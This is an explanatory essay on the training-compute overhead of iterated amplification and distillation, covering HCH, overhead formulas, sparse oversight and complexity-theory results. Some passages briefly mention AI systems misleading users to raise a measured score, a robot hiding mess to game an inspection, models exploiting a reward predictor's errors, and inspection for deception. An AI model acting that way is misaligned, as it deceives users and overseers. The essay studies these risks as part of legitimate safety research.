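# Does distillation keep the training cost of iterated amplification within a constant factor?

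## Iterated amplification and the claim about its cost

Iterated amplification is a method for training a machine-learning model on tasks that no person can do or judge unaided. Paul Christiano proposed it as a safety technique. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) reported the first experiments with it.

Iterated amplification is meant for tasks where a training signal is hard to get. A model learns from correct answers that it can copy or from scores for what it did. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a set of photographs, but nobody can readily supply correct answers or scores for economic policy or the security of a large computer network. A developer will then tend to use something measurable, such as how satisfied users say they are, and a strong model may raise that number by misleading the users. Iterated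 amplification tries to build the missing signal from answers to easier questions.

### One question, split into many

Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transit system. A person who judges the designs at a glance will judge badly, and data on how such systems turn out arrives ten years late. The person could do better by asking which design is more useful, which costs less overall, and what risks each one carries. Each of these questions can be split again. Comparing total cost, for instance, requires estimating construction, maintenance, and non-financial drawbacks such as disruption, and deciding how to weigh money now against money later. Estimating the construction cost requires finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs from them.

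Copies of the model under training answer the subquestions, and the person weighs their answers, including value judgments, to reach a verdict. This procedure is called *amplification*, and the person and the model copies together are the *amplified overseer*. The overseer is slow because each answer takes several model calls and some human thought. The next step, *distillation*, therefore trains a fast model to give the overseer's answer directly. The fast model can learn by imitation or by reinforcement learning that uses the overseer's judgment as the reward. A *round* is one amplification followed by one distillation.

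The rounds build on each other. At the start the model answers at random, so its help is worthless and the person can settle only the questions that need no help. The model learns those. Now the person can split slightly harder questions into pieces that the model has already mastered, and the model learns the harder ones too. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) lists two assumptions behind this. People must be able to do very small instances of the task, and given a larger piece they must be able to see what smaller pieces it consists of. They need not divide the work well. If ten copies together do even ten per cent better than one copy alone, Christiano and colleagues argue, the overseer is still ahead of the model and the model still has something to learn from it. (Small steps have a price, of course: more of them.)

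In the 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained one model continuously instead of training a fresh model each round, and the training target improved as the model did. A round here means the period in which the model masters one more level of difficulty. They also trained a second model to predict how the expert splits questions and combines answers, so that the expert did not have to take part in every training example.

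If distillation were perfect and the rounds never stopped, the model would answer like a person consulting a model, which would itself answer like a person consulting a model, and so on without end. Christiano named this ideal HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes it as a massive tree of people who consult each other, and adds that reaching it exactly would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. HCH matters mainly because the case for trusting the finished model rests on trusting the tree. Questions of cost concern the tree cut off at some finite depth.

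### Why nobody can run the tree

If every question splits into b subquestions and the splitting continues for d levels, the bottom level holds b^d questions. With b = 2 and d = 20, the bottom level has 1,048,576 questions and the whole tree has 2,097,151. With three subquestions each, as at the top of the transit example, the bottom level alone has about 3.5 billion. Each further level multiplies the number of bottom-level questions by b. The whole tree produces only one answer, and training a model takes a great many answers.

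With distillation, the overseer in each round descends only one level, because the current model already gives in one step answers that would otherwise need a whole subtree. Suppose again that b = 2, and that a model stands in for the person. Each training answer then takes three model calls, two for the subquestions and one to combine the results (a real person or stand-in would take a few more steps, which changes only the constant). If each round uses a million training answers, twenty rounds need 60 million calls. Running a million trees of depth 20 in full would need about 2.1 trillion, some 35,000 times as many. Both figures exclude the training itself. With distillation, the number of calls grows in proportion to depth rather than exponentially, provided that the model has learned the lower levels by the time the higher ones rely on them.

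The finished model answers questions without building the tree. Christiano and colleagues call the decomposition "an artifact of training". The model learns to produce the answers, and may do so by an entirely different procedure from the one that generated them. For example, a model trained on transit questions need not consider maintenance costs separately. Christiano and colleagues consider this freedom important because they concede that splitting an interesting problem into independent pieces is often much less efficient than treating it whole.

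So using the distilled model takes only one pass through one model, however large the tree it imitates. If an ordinarily trained model of the same size would take the same compute to run, amplification adds no compute at use, and any extra compute goes into training. This assumes that a model of practical size can learn to do what the tree does. Hubinger says explicitly that the model must compress its targets considerably for the method to be competitive.

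### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that distillation keeps the computation needed for amplification under control may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another. Here the *baseline* is the training run that would produce a comparable model without amplification, C is the computation that run takes, and the *overhead factor* is the total computation divided by C.

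1. **A fixed additive cost.** Training takes C + c, where c stays the same however hard the task or capable the model. As C grows, the overhead factor sinks towards 1.
2. **A constant multiple.** Training takes at most K × C for some fixed K. The safe method may always cost twice as much, say, but it never costs a hundred times as much merely because the task is harder.
3. **A constant cost per round.** Each round adds at most a fixed share q of the baseline, so that n rounds take (1 + qn) × C. The work in a round has a bound, and the total has one only if n does.

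Invented numbers show how far apart these lie. Let c be 100 units of computation, K be 2 and q be one tenth.

| Task | Baseline cost | Rounds | Factor, fixed addition | Factor, constant multiple | Factor, constant cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 | 5 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Harder | 10,000 | 20 | 1.01 | 2 | 3 |
| Very hard | 1,000,000 | 200 | 1.0001 | 2 | 21 |

On the easy task the third version looks better than the second, and anyone who tested only easy tasks would prefer it.

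Christiano has argued for the first and most ambitious version. In his essay *ai control on cheap*, which appears on Arbital, he aims for "modest additive overhead" that doesn't depend on the complexity of the problem or the capability of the AI. His example is a related scheme in which a person, with AI assistants, rates a system's actions, but he means the point generally. The overseer may spend several hours and hundreds of queries on a decision that the system made in a minute, but this doesn't slow the system down afterwards, because the overseer only produces training data. He also suggests that an aligned system a tenth as efficient as its rivals would be good enough, since it could serve as the teacher of an efficient one.

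Christiano expects the cost of the data to be an additive term because the expensive feedback has to teach only what people want, while the system can learn the skill the task requires from cheap data. This is plausible for human feedback but less obviously true of computation in iterated amplification, where the overseer's answers are supposed to teach the skill as well as the preferences. Christiano presents the argument as informal, without a worked-out theory, and says that success is not obvious. He also does not think safety depends on it, since an aligned system that cost ten per cent more, or even twice as much, might be acceptable.

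The 2018 experiments bear most directly on the second version. They needed roughly twice as much computation per question as supervised learning, and somewhat more training steps. The phrase "within a constant factor" also refers to this version.

The third version follows most naturally from the method's structure. A reader's comment on Paul Christiano's post *Humans consulting HCH* describes a similar recursion. Level 0 is a trained prediction of what the person says, level n is a trained prediction of level n − 1, and every level requires its own training process. If each process started from scratch and cost as much as the baseline, q would be 1 and a twenty-level tree would cost about twenty times the baseline. A single model that trains continuously may cost far less, because what it learns at one level carries over to the next. It may also add no cost at the easy levels, if an ordinary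 training run would have to pass through them too. Under those conditions the third version approaches the second. The method's definition doesn't guarantee these conditions, so whether they hold is an empirical question.

The result can depend as much on the choice of baseline as on the choice of version. In the 2018 experiments the baseline was supervised learning from correct answers, which the experimenters could compute because the tasks were toy problems. No list of correct answers exists for the transit plan. The baseline there would more likely be the one Christiano has in mind in the Arbital essay, a reinforcement learner trained on an easy-to-measure reward such as the money it earns. Such a learner may be quicker to train because it learns something other than what people want, so a method that needs at most twice as much training as supervised learning may need more than twice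 as much as this learner.

### Why the factor matters

If safe training cost a thousand times as much as unsafe training, few developers would use it, and those who did would fall behind the rest. Hubinger compared eleven proposals while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk. One of his four tests was *training competitiveness*, which is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training procedure without losing that lead. He distinguishes it from *performance competitiveness*, which is whether the resulting model is good enough at the things people want from advanced AI. For iterated amplification, performance competitiveness depends on whether HCH could solve the problem at all, and training competitiveness depends on the cost of getting a model that approximates HCH.

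The test is looser than any of the three formulas. A developer two years ahead can tolerate a factor that a developer two months ahead could not, so a constant multiple is neither necessary nor sufficient. A factor of 21 might be acceptable if the lead were long and the task worth it, while a constant K of 500 would be useless. A bound independent of difficulty does offer some assurance that a method affordable today will stay affordable as the tasks get harder, which is when its proponents most want developers to use it.

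Hubinger is hopeful about *imitative amplification*, the variant in which the model learns purely by imitating its amplified overseer, but on two conditions. The first is that imitation gives a rich enough signal for a model to learn from few examples. He thinks that imitating human language, combined with other techniques for saving data, will probably be competitive for mainly intellectual work such as general decision-making, but probably not for fine motor control. If the economic uses of advanced AI are mostly intellectual, the method meets this condition. The second is that ordinary training produces a model transparent enough to pass a safety check he adds to the method, in which the overseer periodically inspects the model for deception. Otherwise, training could not continue at a competitive cost.

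He was more tentative in a 2020 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*, where he said "we really don't know" about the method's training competitiveness. He worried about how hard it would be to collect enough human data, but was somewhat encouraged that GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's language models at the time, had done very well on a similar kind of imitation.

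Neither of his conditions concerns the number of rounds or the computation needed to produce the targets. He assesses whether imitation is an efficient way to learn, which affects the baseline's training compute as well as amplification's. His assessment therefore doesn't provide an estimate of the overhead factor.

Practice since then gives better support for the distillation step. According to Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, developers can now cheaply reproduce most or all of a stronger model's performance by training a weaker one on its outputs. If the stronger model gained its abilities through reinforcement learning, copying them costs far less than that training did. But in these cases the stronger model already exists and has been paid for. In iterated amplification, the teacher is a committee of copies of the student, and the total cost includes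 both creating the teacher and learning from it in every round.

The amount of computation iterated amplification requires is now of interest beyond AI safety. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* describes iterated distillation and amplification as a possible route to recursive self-improvement, in which a laboratory uses computation to let its models think longer and trains their successors on the results. If each round takes little computation and the gains continue, the loop could speed up AI development in general.

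The claim may fail for two reasons. Each model learns from an overseer built out of earlier, imperfect models, so errors may grow from round to round until correcting them takes more work than distillation saves. The number of rounds needed may also keep growing with task difficulty, in which case the total training cost would outgrow any constant multiple of the baseline, even if the cost per round did not rise.

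## The computation needed for one round

A round of amplification uses computation both to produce the overseer's answers and to train the model on them, while supervised learning from known answers uses it only for training. The proportional increase in computation depends on how much the overseer uses to produce an answer compared with how much the model uses to learn it.

### Counting passes through the model

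A convenient unit of computation is the *forward pass*, in which a model reads its input once and computes an output. Training adds a *backward pass*, which computes how to change each of the model's weights to reduce the error. Both passes consist mostly of matrix multiplications. Each multiplication in the forward pass requires two of the same size in the backward pass, one to find the change to a layer's weights and one to carry the error to the layer below (*Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, 2026). A training step therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) gives the usual approximation of 2NT operations for a forward pass and 6NT for a training step, where N is the number of weights and T is the number of tokens (words or parts of words). This approximation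 omits the work of comparing tokens with one another, which is comparable to the rest only when the number of tokens in the text exceeds about six times the model's internal width, or about 25,000 tokens for a width of 4,096.

Suppose that the overseer makes k model calls to produce one answer, and that the model then trains on that answer E times. Producing the answer takes k passes and training on it takes 3E, so

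overhead factor per example = (3E + k) / (3E) = 1 + k/(3E).

The baseline is supervised learning on correct answers that take no computation to obtain, with the same model, the same number of examples and the same number of uses of each example. Christiano and colleagues do not give such a formula. The formula here is a deliberate simplification. It treats every call as one pass of the same length through a model of the same size, and it leaves out the person's time and the training of the model that imitates the person.

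In the 2018 experiments, the overseer called the student between 3 and 10 times for each answer and called the stand-in for the expert as often, so k was at most 20. The model trained on each answer about ten times before the experimenters dropped it from the dataset. With k = 20 and E = 10, the factor is about 1.7, a little under the rough doubling that Christiano and colleagues reported. If k were 1,600, which is on the scale of the search that some Go programs run before each move, and the model used each answer only once, the factor would be 534. As long as k stayed the same, the factor would too, so the method would remain within a constant multiple of its baseline while using several hundred times as much computation.

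| Calls per answer (k) | Each answer used once | Used 10 times | Used 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| 20 | 7.7 | 1.7 | 1.07 |
| 1,600 | 534 | 54 | 6.3 |

Christiano thought society might accept a doubled cost, which corresponds to k = 3E. That allows thirty calls if the model uses each answer ten times, but only three if it uses each answer once.

Reusing answers can reduce the computation needed, but only up to a point. A model learns less from an answer each time the answer is repeated, and may end up memorising it. In iterated amplification, answers also become outdated, because the overseer improves along with the model and older answers came from a weaker overseer.

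Reinforcement learning allows even less reuse. The model learns from scores for its own attempts, and Gholipour and Assuncao (2026) point out in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that developers have to keep generating new attempts because the model changes with every update. So E is close to 1. The baseline is also higher, at four passes per attempt, because an ordinary reinforcement learner uses one pass to generate each attempt and three to train on it. If an amplified overseer judges every attempt with k calls, the factor is about 1 + k/4.

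Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, measured how computation divides when the judge is itself a model. They trained language models on mathematics problems under fixed computing budgets, using either rule-based rewards, which take almost no computation, or scores from a separate judge model. For a model of 3 billion parameters, the best division they found put about 72% of the computation into updating the model under rule-based rewards, but only about 44% when a judge of 7 billion parameters scored the work. Each unit of computation spent on updating therefore required a total of about 1.4 units with rule-based rewards and 2.3 with the judge, or about 1.6 times as much. The rough count gives nearly the same ratio, because one call to a judge more than twice the model's size adds 2.3 passes to the baseline's four. This agreement may be partly luck, because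 Wilhelm and Kao picked the best of several divisions for each reward and trained only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

Much larger values of k also occur in current practice. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes training a small model to suggest ideas that guide a larger model's attempts at a problem. To score eight candidate suggestions, the researchers run the larger model 1,024 times and a judge another 1,024 times before the small model takes a single training step. These 256 calls per suggestion account for nearly all of the training computation, and they go to a bigger model than the one being trained. The researchers accept this because they train only once and because the small model, when used, adds less than 0.3% to the computation needed for the answers it guides.

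The formula can understate the machine time the overseer needs. In training, a model processes all the tokens of a finished text together. In generation, each new token needs its own pass after the one before, and the processors spend much of that time waiting for data from memory (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026). *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation can take 70% of the computational resources in reinforcement learning when outputs run up to 16,000 tokens. Its share would be 25% if it took one pass for every three in training, so a share of 70% means that generating a token occupies the machines for as long as about seven training passes. Weighting the overseer's calls by seven raises the factor from 1.7 to 5.7. The increase should be much smaller for short answers, such as those in the 2018 experiments.

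Calls can also take less computation than the formula assumes. The 2018 tasks asked many questions about one large set of facts, such as a map of connections between 64 points. Christiano and colleagues split the model into a part that reads the facts and a part that answers a question about them. They ran the reading part once for all the questions and subquestions about the same facts, which sped up training by an order of magnitude. Supervised learning can share the reading across questions too, so not all of this speedup reduces the overhead factor, but the extra subquestions take far less computation than separate full runs of the model.

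### Why the cost of the tree disappears

These figures don't depend on the depth of the tree, because the overseer goes down only one level per round. One of the 2018 puzzles shows why one level can be enough.

Suppose a fixed way of shuffling 64 cards always sends the card in a given position to the same new position. To find where a card ends up after 32 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 16, and then where a card in that position goes after 16 more. Each of these questions splits in the same way, down to single shuffles, which one can look up directly. Answering one question through the full tree takes 32 lookups. For 1,048,576 shuffles, which is 20 doublings, it takes more than a million lookups for one card and about 67 million for all 64.

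Using a table takes far less computation. The first column records where each position leads after one shuffle, the next after two shuffles, then four, eight and so on. Filling in each column takes two lookups in the previous column for each of the 64 positions, so twenty columns take 2,560 lookups and give the answer for every card. Computer scientists call this *dynamic programming*, which means solving small problems first and storing the answers to reuse in larger ones. Christiano and colleagues describe iterated amplification, along with related methods for playing board games, as an analogue of dynamic programming in which neural networks replace the lookup tables. In the shuffling example, each round of amplification corresponds to filling in one more column.

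The analogy fails, however, because the table works for only one shuffle, while the model gets a new shuffle with each problem. The number of possible shuffles of 64 cards has 90 digits, so no table could hold them all. The model has to learn a procedure that also works on shuffles it has never seen, and carry it out in a single pass of fixed size.

So the saving depends on what the questions have in common. If a tree has a million unrelated bottom-level questions, a table would need a row for each, and filling it in would take as much computation as running the tree. Dynamic programming saves work only where the same subquestion recurs. A trained model can also save work where subquestions are merely similar, which is why there is hope of applying the method to messy problems like transit planning. But if the questions at some level share no structure that the model can pick up, it has to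 learn them case by case, and the extra training examples use up the computation that distillation was meant to save.

The training questions must also include the subquestions that the overseer will ask, or the overseer will ask the model questions it hasn't learned to answer. In the 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues chose the questions so that every subquestion of a likely question was also reasonably likely to appear in training. They expect that in realistic tasks the designer would have to construct such a mixture, starting with the questions people care about and adding the subquestions that come up in answering them. A broader mixture requires more examples and uses more of the model's capacity.

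### What has to stay fixed

If a round uses M training answers and one pass takes p units of computation, the whole round takes M × (3E + k) × p units. Bounding this total therefore requires limits on the number of calls per answer, the number of answers, the number of times each answer is used, and the computation per pass, which grows with model size and text length.

A round with a million answers, k = 20 and E = 10 takes 50 million passes. If a later round has harder questions and needs twice as many calls per answer, twice as many answers and a model twice as large, it takes 5.6 times as much computation. The overhead factor per example rises only from 1.7 to 2.3, because the baseline in that formula also includes the larger model and the additional examples. This comparison is fair if ordinary training on the harder task would have needed them too. But if amplification needs them because,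 say, the model must learn thousands of kinds of subquestion that would never come up in ordinary training, the factor per example leaves out most of the extra computation.

If every round takes ten per cent more computation than the one before, the twentieth takes about six times as much as the first.

In the 2018 experiments, the experimenters chose a fixed k. This suited the puzzles because each question split into a few parts in the same way at every level. But a person judging a transit plan may want three subquestions or three hundred, and the method's definition doesn't limit the number.

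### Consulting the overseer rarely

In essays from 2015 and 2016, before the first experiments, Christiano was willing to let the overseer use a great deal of computation, as long as it was rarely needed during training.

Christiano first asked how good the overseer has to be. Let A be the score that an overseer gives an action after long deliberation, and V the action's true value to people. Training a system to maximise A gives the same behaviour as training it to maximise V if A and V have the same expected value for every action, given any evidence the system might have. The overseer may therefore make mistakes, as long as the system could not have predicted them. This makes it harder to keep k small, because the overseer must see at least as much of what matters as the system does, so a stronger system needs a better-informed overseer. Christiano thought the condition realistic, though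 far from certain, because the overseer has much more time than the system and has assistants that are just as capable.

To reduce the computation, he suggested combining A with a reward R that is easy to compute, such as the money the system earns. The system receives R in every trial. In a randomly chosen fraction ε of the trials, the overseer also works out A, and the system receives an extra reward of (A − R)/ε. The extra reward averages ε × (A − R)/ε = A − R across all trials, so the total reward averages exactly A. This makes the total reward an *unbiased estimator* of A, although any single reward may be far off.

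The overhead factor for a reinforcement learner falls from 1 + k/4 to 1 + εk/4. With k = 1,600 and ε = 0.001, it falls from 401 to 1.4.

The drawback is that the rewards are noisy. Suppose that the low-compute measure wrongly gives an action R = 1 when A = 0. With ε at one in a thousand, an average of 999 trials out of 1,000 give a reward of 1, and the remaining one gives −999, for the correct average of zero. But a system that tries this action 200 times has an 82% chance of never receiving the correction, and until it does, it learns that the action is excellent. When the correction does come, it is so large that it can outweigh everything else the system was learning.

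If D is the typical gap between A and R, the corrections add a variance of about D²/ε. Halving ε doubles this variance, so the system needs more trials to average it out. Past some point, consulting the overseer less often adds more work in training than it saves in oversight.

A rough calculation (not Christiano's) gives an idea of where that point lies. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise that training has to cope with anyway, and assume that the number of trials needed grows in proportion to the total variance. The overhead factor is then (1 + D²/(s²ε)) × (1 + εk/4). It is lowest when ε = 2D/(s√k), and its value there is (1 + D√k/(2s))². For k = 1,600 this gives:

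| Typical error of the cheap reward, relative to ordinary noise (D/s) | Best share of trials to check (ε) | Overhead factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 40 | 121 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 200 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 2,000 | 1.4 |

The same overseer can therefore multiply the computation needed for training by 121 or increase it by less than half, depending on how well the predictor anticipates the overseer's verdicts. Christiano's rule of thumb was to set ε roughly equal to the predictor's typical error, which makes a typical correction about 1 in size, no larger than an ordinary reward.

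He also proposed a better predictor than money, a separate model A′ that is trained to predict the overseer's score from everything available, including R, and is then used in place of R. He argued that the overseer's feedback has to teach only what people want. If so, A′ should be no harder to train for a harder task. The developer can reduce the amount of feedback needed by sending the overseer the trials from which A′ would learn most. Christiano thought that a capable system would need very little feedback to know what people want, and that the minimum frequency of consulting the overseer depends on the need to guard against adversarial errors, which something is actively exploiting.

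For the overhead to be additive, ε must keep shrinking as training runs get longer, so that the total number of consultations levels off. If ε stays at one in a thousand while a harder task takes ten times as many trials, the overseer does ten times as much work. The overhead is then a constant multiple, not the fixed addition that Christiano was aiming for. ε can keep shrinking only if A′ keeps getting more accurate. This could happen if a model can learn what people approve of once and then apply that everywhere. It seems less likely if harder tasks keep raising new questions about what people want, or if stronger systems get better at finding actions that A′ misjudges.

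Christiano's 2016 proposal ALBA, a forerunner of iterated amplification in which a person trains a weak agent and then works with it to train a stronger one, depended on the same economy. Its efficiency rested on rare oversight and on a form of *semi-supervised reinforcement learning* that did not yet exist. In his slides of the following year, Christiano (2017), in *Scalable AI control*, asked for an aligned system "nearly as efficient as the benchmark" and listed semi-supervised learning among the many problems to solve. (The main function in the code on the slides has the name "hopefully_aligned_agent".)

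*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Christiano wrote with Dario Amodei and others, defines the missing technique. A system sees its reward in only a small fraction of trials but must do well in all of them. The aim is for it to learn almost as fast as if it saw the reward every time. Ignoring the trials where it can't see the reward is the simplest approach, but makes learning very slow. A cleaning robot whose real reward is a detailed inspection might discover that asking "is the room clean?" predicts the result well, and later that looking for visible dirt takes even less effort and is nearly as good. If the robot hid the mess under a rug, visible dirt would stop predicting the inspection result, so the robot would have a reason not to hide it. As a first experiment, the paper suggests simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward shown in a random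 tenth of the trials.

Soon afterwards, *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formalised the case in which a reward is available in a few settings and the agent must learn to act well in many more. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020), Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm with a limited number of human reward annotations, and it performed almost as well as it did with the true reward. They also found that an imperfect reward model could still produce useful behaviour. This supports Christiano's hopes for A′, although a robot arm gives a learner far fewer ways to exploit its reward model than economic policy would.

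*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) tested the combination of cheap scores with occasional expensive ones more directly, with less encouraging results. Like Christiano, Chaganty and colleagues used a cheap automatic score throughout and human judgments to remove its bias, in their case to measure the quality of computer-written summaries and answers. They saved only 7–13% of the cost of using human judgments alone, and they proved that no other unbiased estimator could have done it for less. The savings were small partly because the automatic scores agreed poorly with people, and partly because of the instructions given to the human judges.

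Language models have made inexpensive judges much better. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compares human-only evaluation with scores from a language model, corrected for that model's error rates. The corrected scores have lower variance under some conditions, and under a wider range of them when the judge is more accurate. Both comparisons, however, are about measuring a fixed system, whereas training changes a system in response to an inexpensive score and may move it towards cases where that score is wrong.

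## How many rounds a harder task needs

The number of rounds, n, depends mainly on the depth of the question tree, which depends on how hard the task is and how the person splits questions.

### One level per round

Suppose the model learns every answer perfectly, and let level 0 contain the questions the person can answer without help. Each round then adds exactly one level. The overseer can't skip a level, because it would need answers the model doesn't have yet. A task of depth d therefore takes d rounds, plus one more if the model first has to learn level 0 from the person.

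The 2018 experiments followed this order. In the card-shuffling puzzle, questions involved 2 to 63 shuffles, which makes five levels because each level doubles the number of shuffles. Christiano and colleagues plotted accuracy for each level. The model first mastered questions with two or three shuffles, which the overseer can answer by looking up single shuffles, and last mastered those with 32 to 63. Throughout, the overseer's accuracy at one level was slightly below the model's accuracy at the level beneath.

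A model that generalises to harder tasks than it was trained on needs fewer rounds. After learning to double 4, 8 and 16 shuffles, it may have learned a rule that also works for 32. A model with broad pretraining, such as a large language model, also starts partway up the tree and needs rounds only for the remaining levels.

### Halving a problem or peeling off a step

If amplification only gave the person more time to think, and each round doubled that time, thirteen rounds would turn one day into 8,192 days, or more than 22 years. If each round added one day instead, reaching 8,192 days would take 8,191 rounds.

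The 2018 puzzles include both kinds of growth. The shuffling puzzle halves at each level. Another puzzle asks for the shortest distance between two points on a map of one-way connections. There the overseer peels off one step at a time. It finds the first point on the way, asks how far the destination is from that point, and adds one. A route of 40 steps then takes about 40 levels. (Most routes in the experiments were probably much shorter. Two connections leave each of the 64 points on average, so about six steps are enough to reach most of the map.)

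The table below assumes that every round costs a tenth of the baseline.

| Steps in the task | Rounds if halving | Overhead factor | Rounds if peeling | Overhead factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6 | 1.6 | 64 | 7.4 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 2 | 1,024 | 103 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 3 | 1,048,576 | about 105,000 |

Even with halving the factor isn't constant, but a task twice as long adds only a tenth to it.

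Some tasks allow either approach. A third puzzle has a list of 64 definitions, each of which sets a variable to a number or to a function of two earlier variables. To evaluate a variable, the overseer looks up its definition and asks for the two variables in it. If every definition referred to the one just before, the questions would go back one line at a time, through up to 56 levels. The overseer could instead ask for the values of all the variables after 32 lines, then include them in a question about the other 32. Repeatedly halving the list this way takes six levels. But each question would then have to include dozens of values, whereas Christiano and colleagues wanted an expert who sees only small parts of a large problem. Halving a long process works only if a description of its state at the midpoint fits into one question.

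For many tasks, the number of levels must grow at least logarithmically with the size of the task, as it does with halving. If an answer depends on N separate facts, each bottom-level question reads one of them, and each higher question splits into at most b subquestions, then the tree needs at least log_b N levels. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) makes the same point about debate, a method in which two models argue before a human judge, noting that even the average of a large data set takes a debate of logarithmic length.

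But debate sometimes needs less depth than amplification. Finding the best of 1,000 holiday destinations by comparing pairs takes ten levels of amplification. In a debate, one model names a destination, the other names a better one if it exists, and the judge compares only those two. Irving and colleagues say amplification can match this if it trains the part that asks subquestions to expose mistakes in the answers, rather than to imitate a person's questions. So the number of rounds depends partly on how the subquestions are chosen.

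Some ways of splitting a question have no fixed depth. In the full version of the shortest-path puzzle, the overseer looks for the first point on the way by asking the model the same question. It then gets a second candidate, either by asking the model again or by picking a random neighbour, and keeps whichever is closer to the destination. Suppose that a point has two neighbours, only one of them on a shortest route, that the model already gives correct distances, and that its mistakes are independent. A model that guesses is wrong half the time. After one round it is wrong 25% of the time, then 9%, 3% and 0.7%, so the number of rounds depends on how much accuracy the developer wants.

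### What the PSPACE result implies

Complexity theory groups problems by how the resources needed to solve them, such as time and memory, grow with the problem's size. *P* contains the problems solvable in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. *PSPACE* contains those solvable with polynomial memory, however long they take. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than P, though nobody has proved it.

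Irving and colleagues model the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm and assume that the debating models play perfectly. Under those assumptions, debates of polynomial length can solve every problem in PSPACE. They note that amplification corresponds to another definition of PSPACE, which uses recursion of polynomial depth.

Recursion of this kind matches polynomial memory because each can simulate the other. A computer can explore a tree one branch at a time, storing only the questions on the current path and the answers it has so far. For a tree of depth 100, it stores about 100 questions at once, although the tree may have 2^100 at the bottom. Conversely, a computer with S bits of memory has 2^S possible states, so it either finishes within 2^S steps or repeats itself forever. Finding its final state is the shuffling puzzle again, with "run the computer for one step" in place of "shuffle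 once", and takes S halvings. For 100 bits, a tree of 100 levels covers about 10^30 steps.

Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) uses a different method to prove that HCH reaches PSPACE. The person carries out one step of the computation and passes the new state to the model as a question. Each question has only one subquestion, so the tree is a chain as long as the computation. For the same 100-bit computer, the chain could have 10^30 levels.

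Both constructions work because they assume that training has already reached its optimum. But a developer who trains one level per round would need 100 rounds for the first and 10^30 for the second. Knowing that a problem is in PSPACE doesn't limit n unless the developer also has a good way to split it. Even then, the limit is polynomial, so n can grow with the task. A computer with 1,000 bits of memory takes 1,000 halvings, and the overhead factor would grow with n even if every round took the same amount of training.

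Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), extends the result to problems that take exponential time and may also need exponential memory. The person works out the computer's state at step i by asking the model about the computer's state at step i − 1 and about the few memory cells nearest to where it is working. The questions stay short, because even a number as large as 2^100 has only 31 digits, but the chain of earlier steps can be exponentially long. Halving no longer helps, since the state at the midpoint may be too large to fit in a question. Unless PSPACE turns out to contain all these problems, no way of splitting the hardest of them can reduce the depth to a polynomial.

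Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and don't expect practical learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE. A reader of Hubinger's first post went further and argued that if no physical machine can solve problems outside P, no trained model will reach the optimum, so arguments that the optimum is safe may not apply to the models people build. Another participant accepted that such arguments don't automatically carry over, but thought this only meant that the method also needs guarantees that hold away from the optimum.

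A task that needs few rounds can still take a great deal of computation, as an example from the debate paper shows. To count the primes below 2^64, a person can repeatedly halve the range and add the counts from the two halves. After 64 levels, each range holds a single number, which can be tested directly. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^32 steps, or about four billion. After 64 rounds of perfect learning, a model would have to give the count in a single pass, and it is doubtful whether a model of fixed size can hold such answers.

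More recent theory has reduced the human effort rather than the depth. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits of the debate the judge needs to inspect grows only logarithmically with the problem's size. This could save a lot of human time, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to train the debaters.

### Several levels at once

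The overseer can split a question through m levels instead of one and ask the current model only the questions at the bottom. The task then takes d/m rounds, and each training answer takes b^m calls to the current model, plus (b^m − 1)/(b − 1) calls to combine the results.

The table shows the options for b = 2 and d = 20. The last two columns give the total forward passes across all rounds for one training answer per round. We assume that training uses each answer ten times, which takes 30 passes per answer.

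| Levels per round (m) | Rounds | Calls to current model per answer | Passes for all calls | Passes including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 60 | 660 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 70 | 370 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 155 | 305 |
| 5 | 4 | 32 | 252 | 372 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 | 4,094 | 4,154 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 2,097,151 | 2,097,181 |

Each round needs the same amount of training computation however many levels (m) it covers, which favours fewer, larger rounds. Calls alone would favour one level per round, because the number of calls grows exponentially with m while the number of rounds is only divided by m. Here, with both included, four levels per round take less than half as much computation as one. Other fixed work also favours a larger m, such as the safety inspection that Hubinger would repeat whenever the model gets a new target to imitate.

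The best m rises slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the fixed training compute per answer. If training took 30,000 passes per answer instead of 30, the best choice in the table would be ten levels per round.

Some critics of the method have suggested a single, very large amplification step. They argue that a big enough group of people with enough time could solve almost anything the iterated method could, and that perhaps 100 or 1,000 of the best researchers would be enough. The model would then learn directly from the group, and errors would pass through only one distillation.

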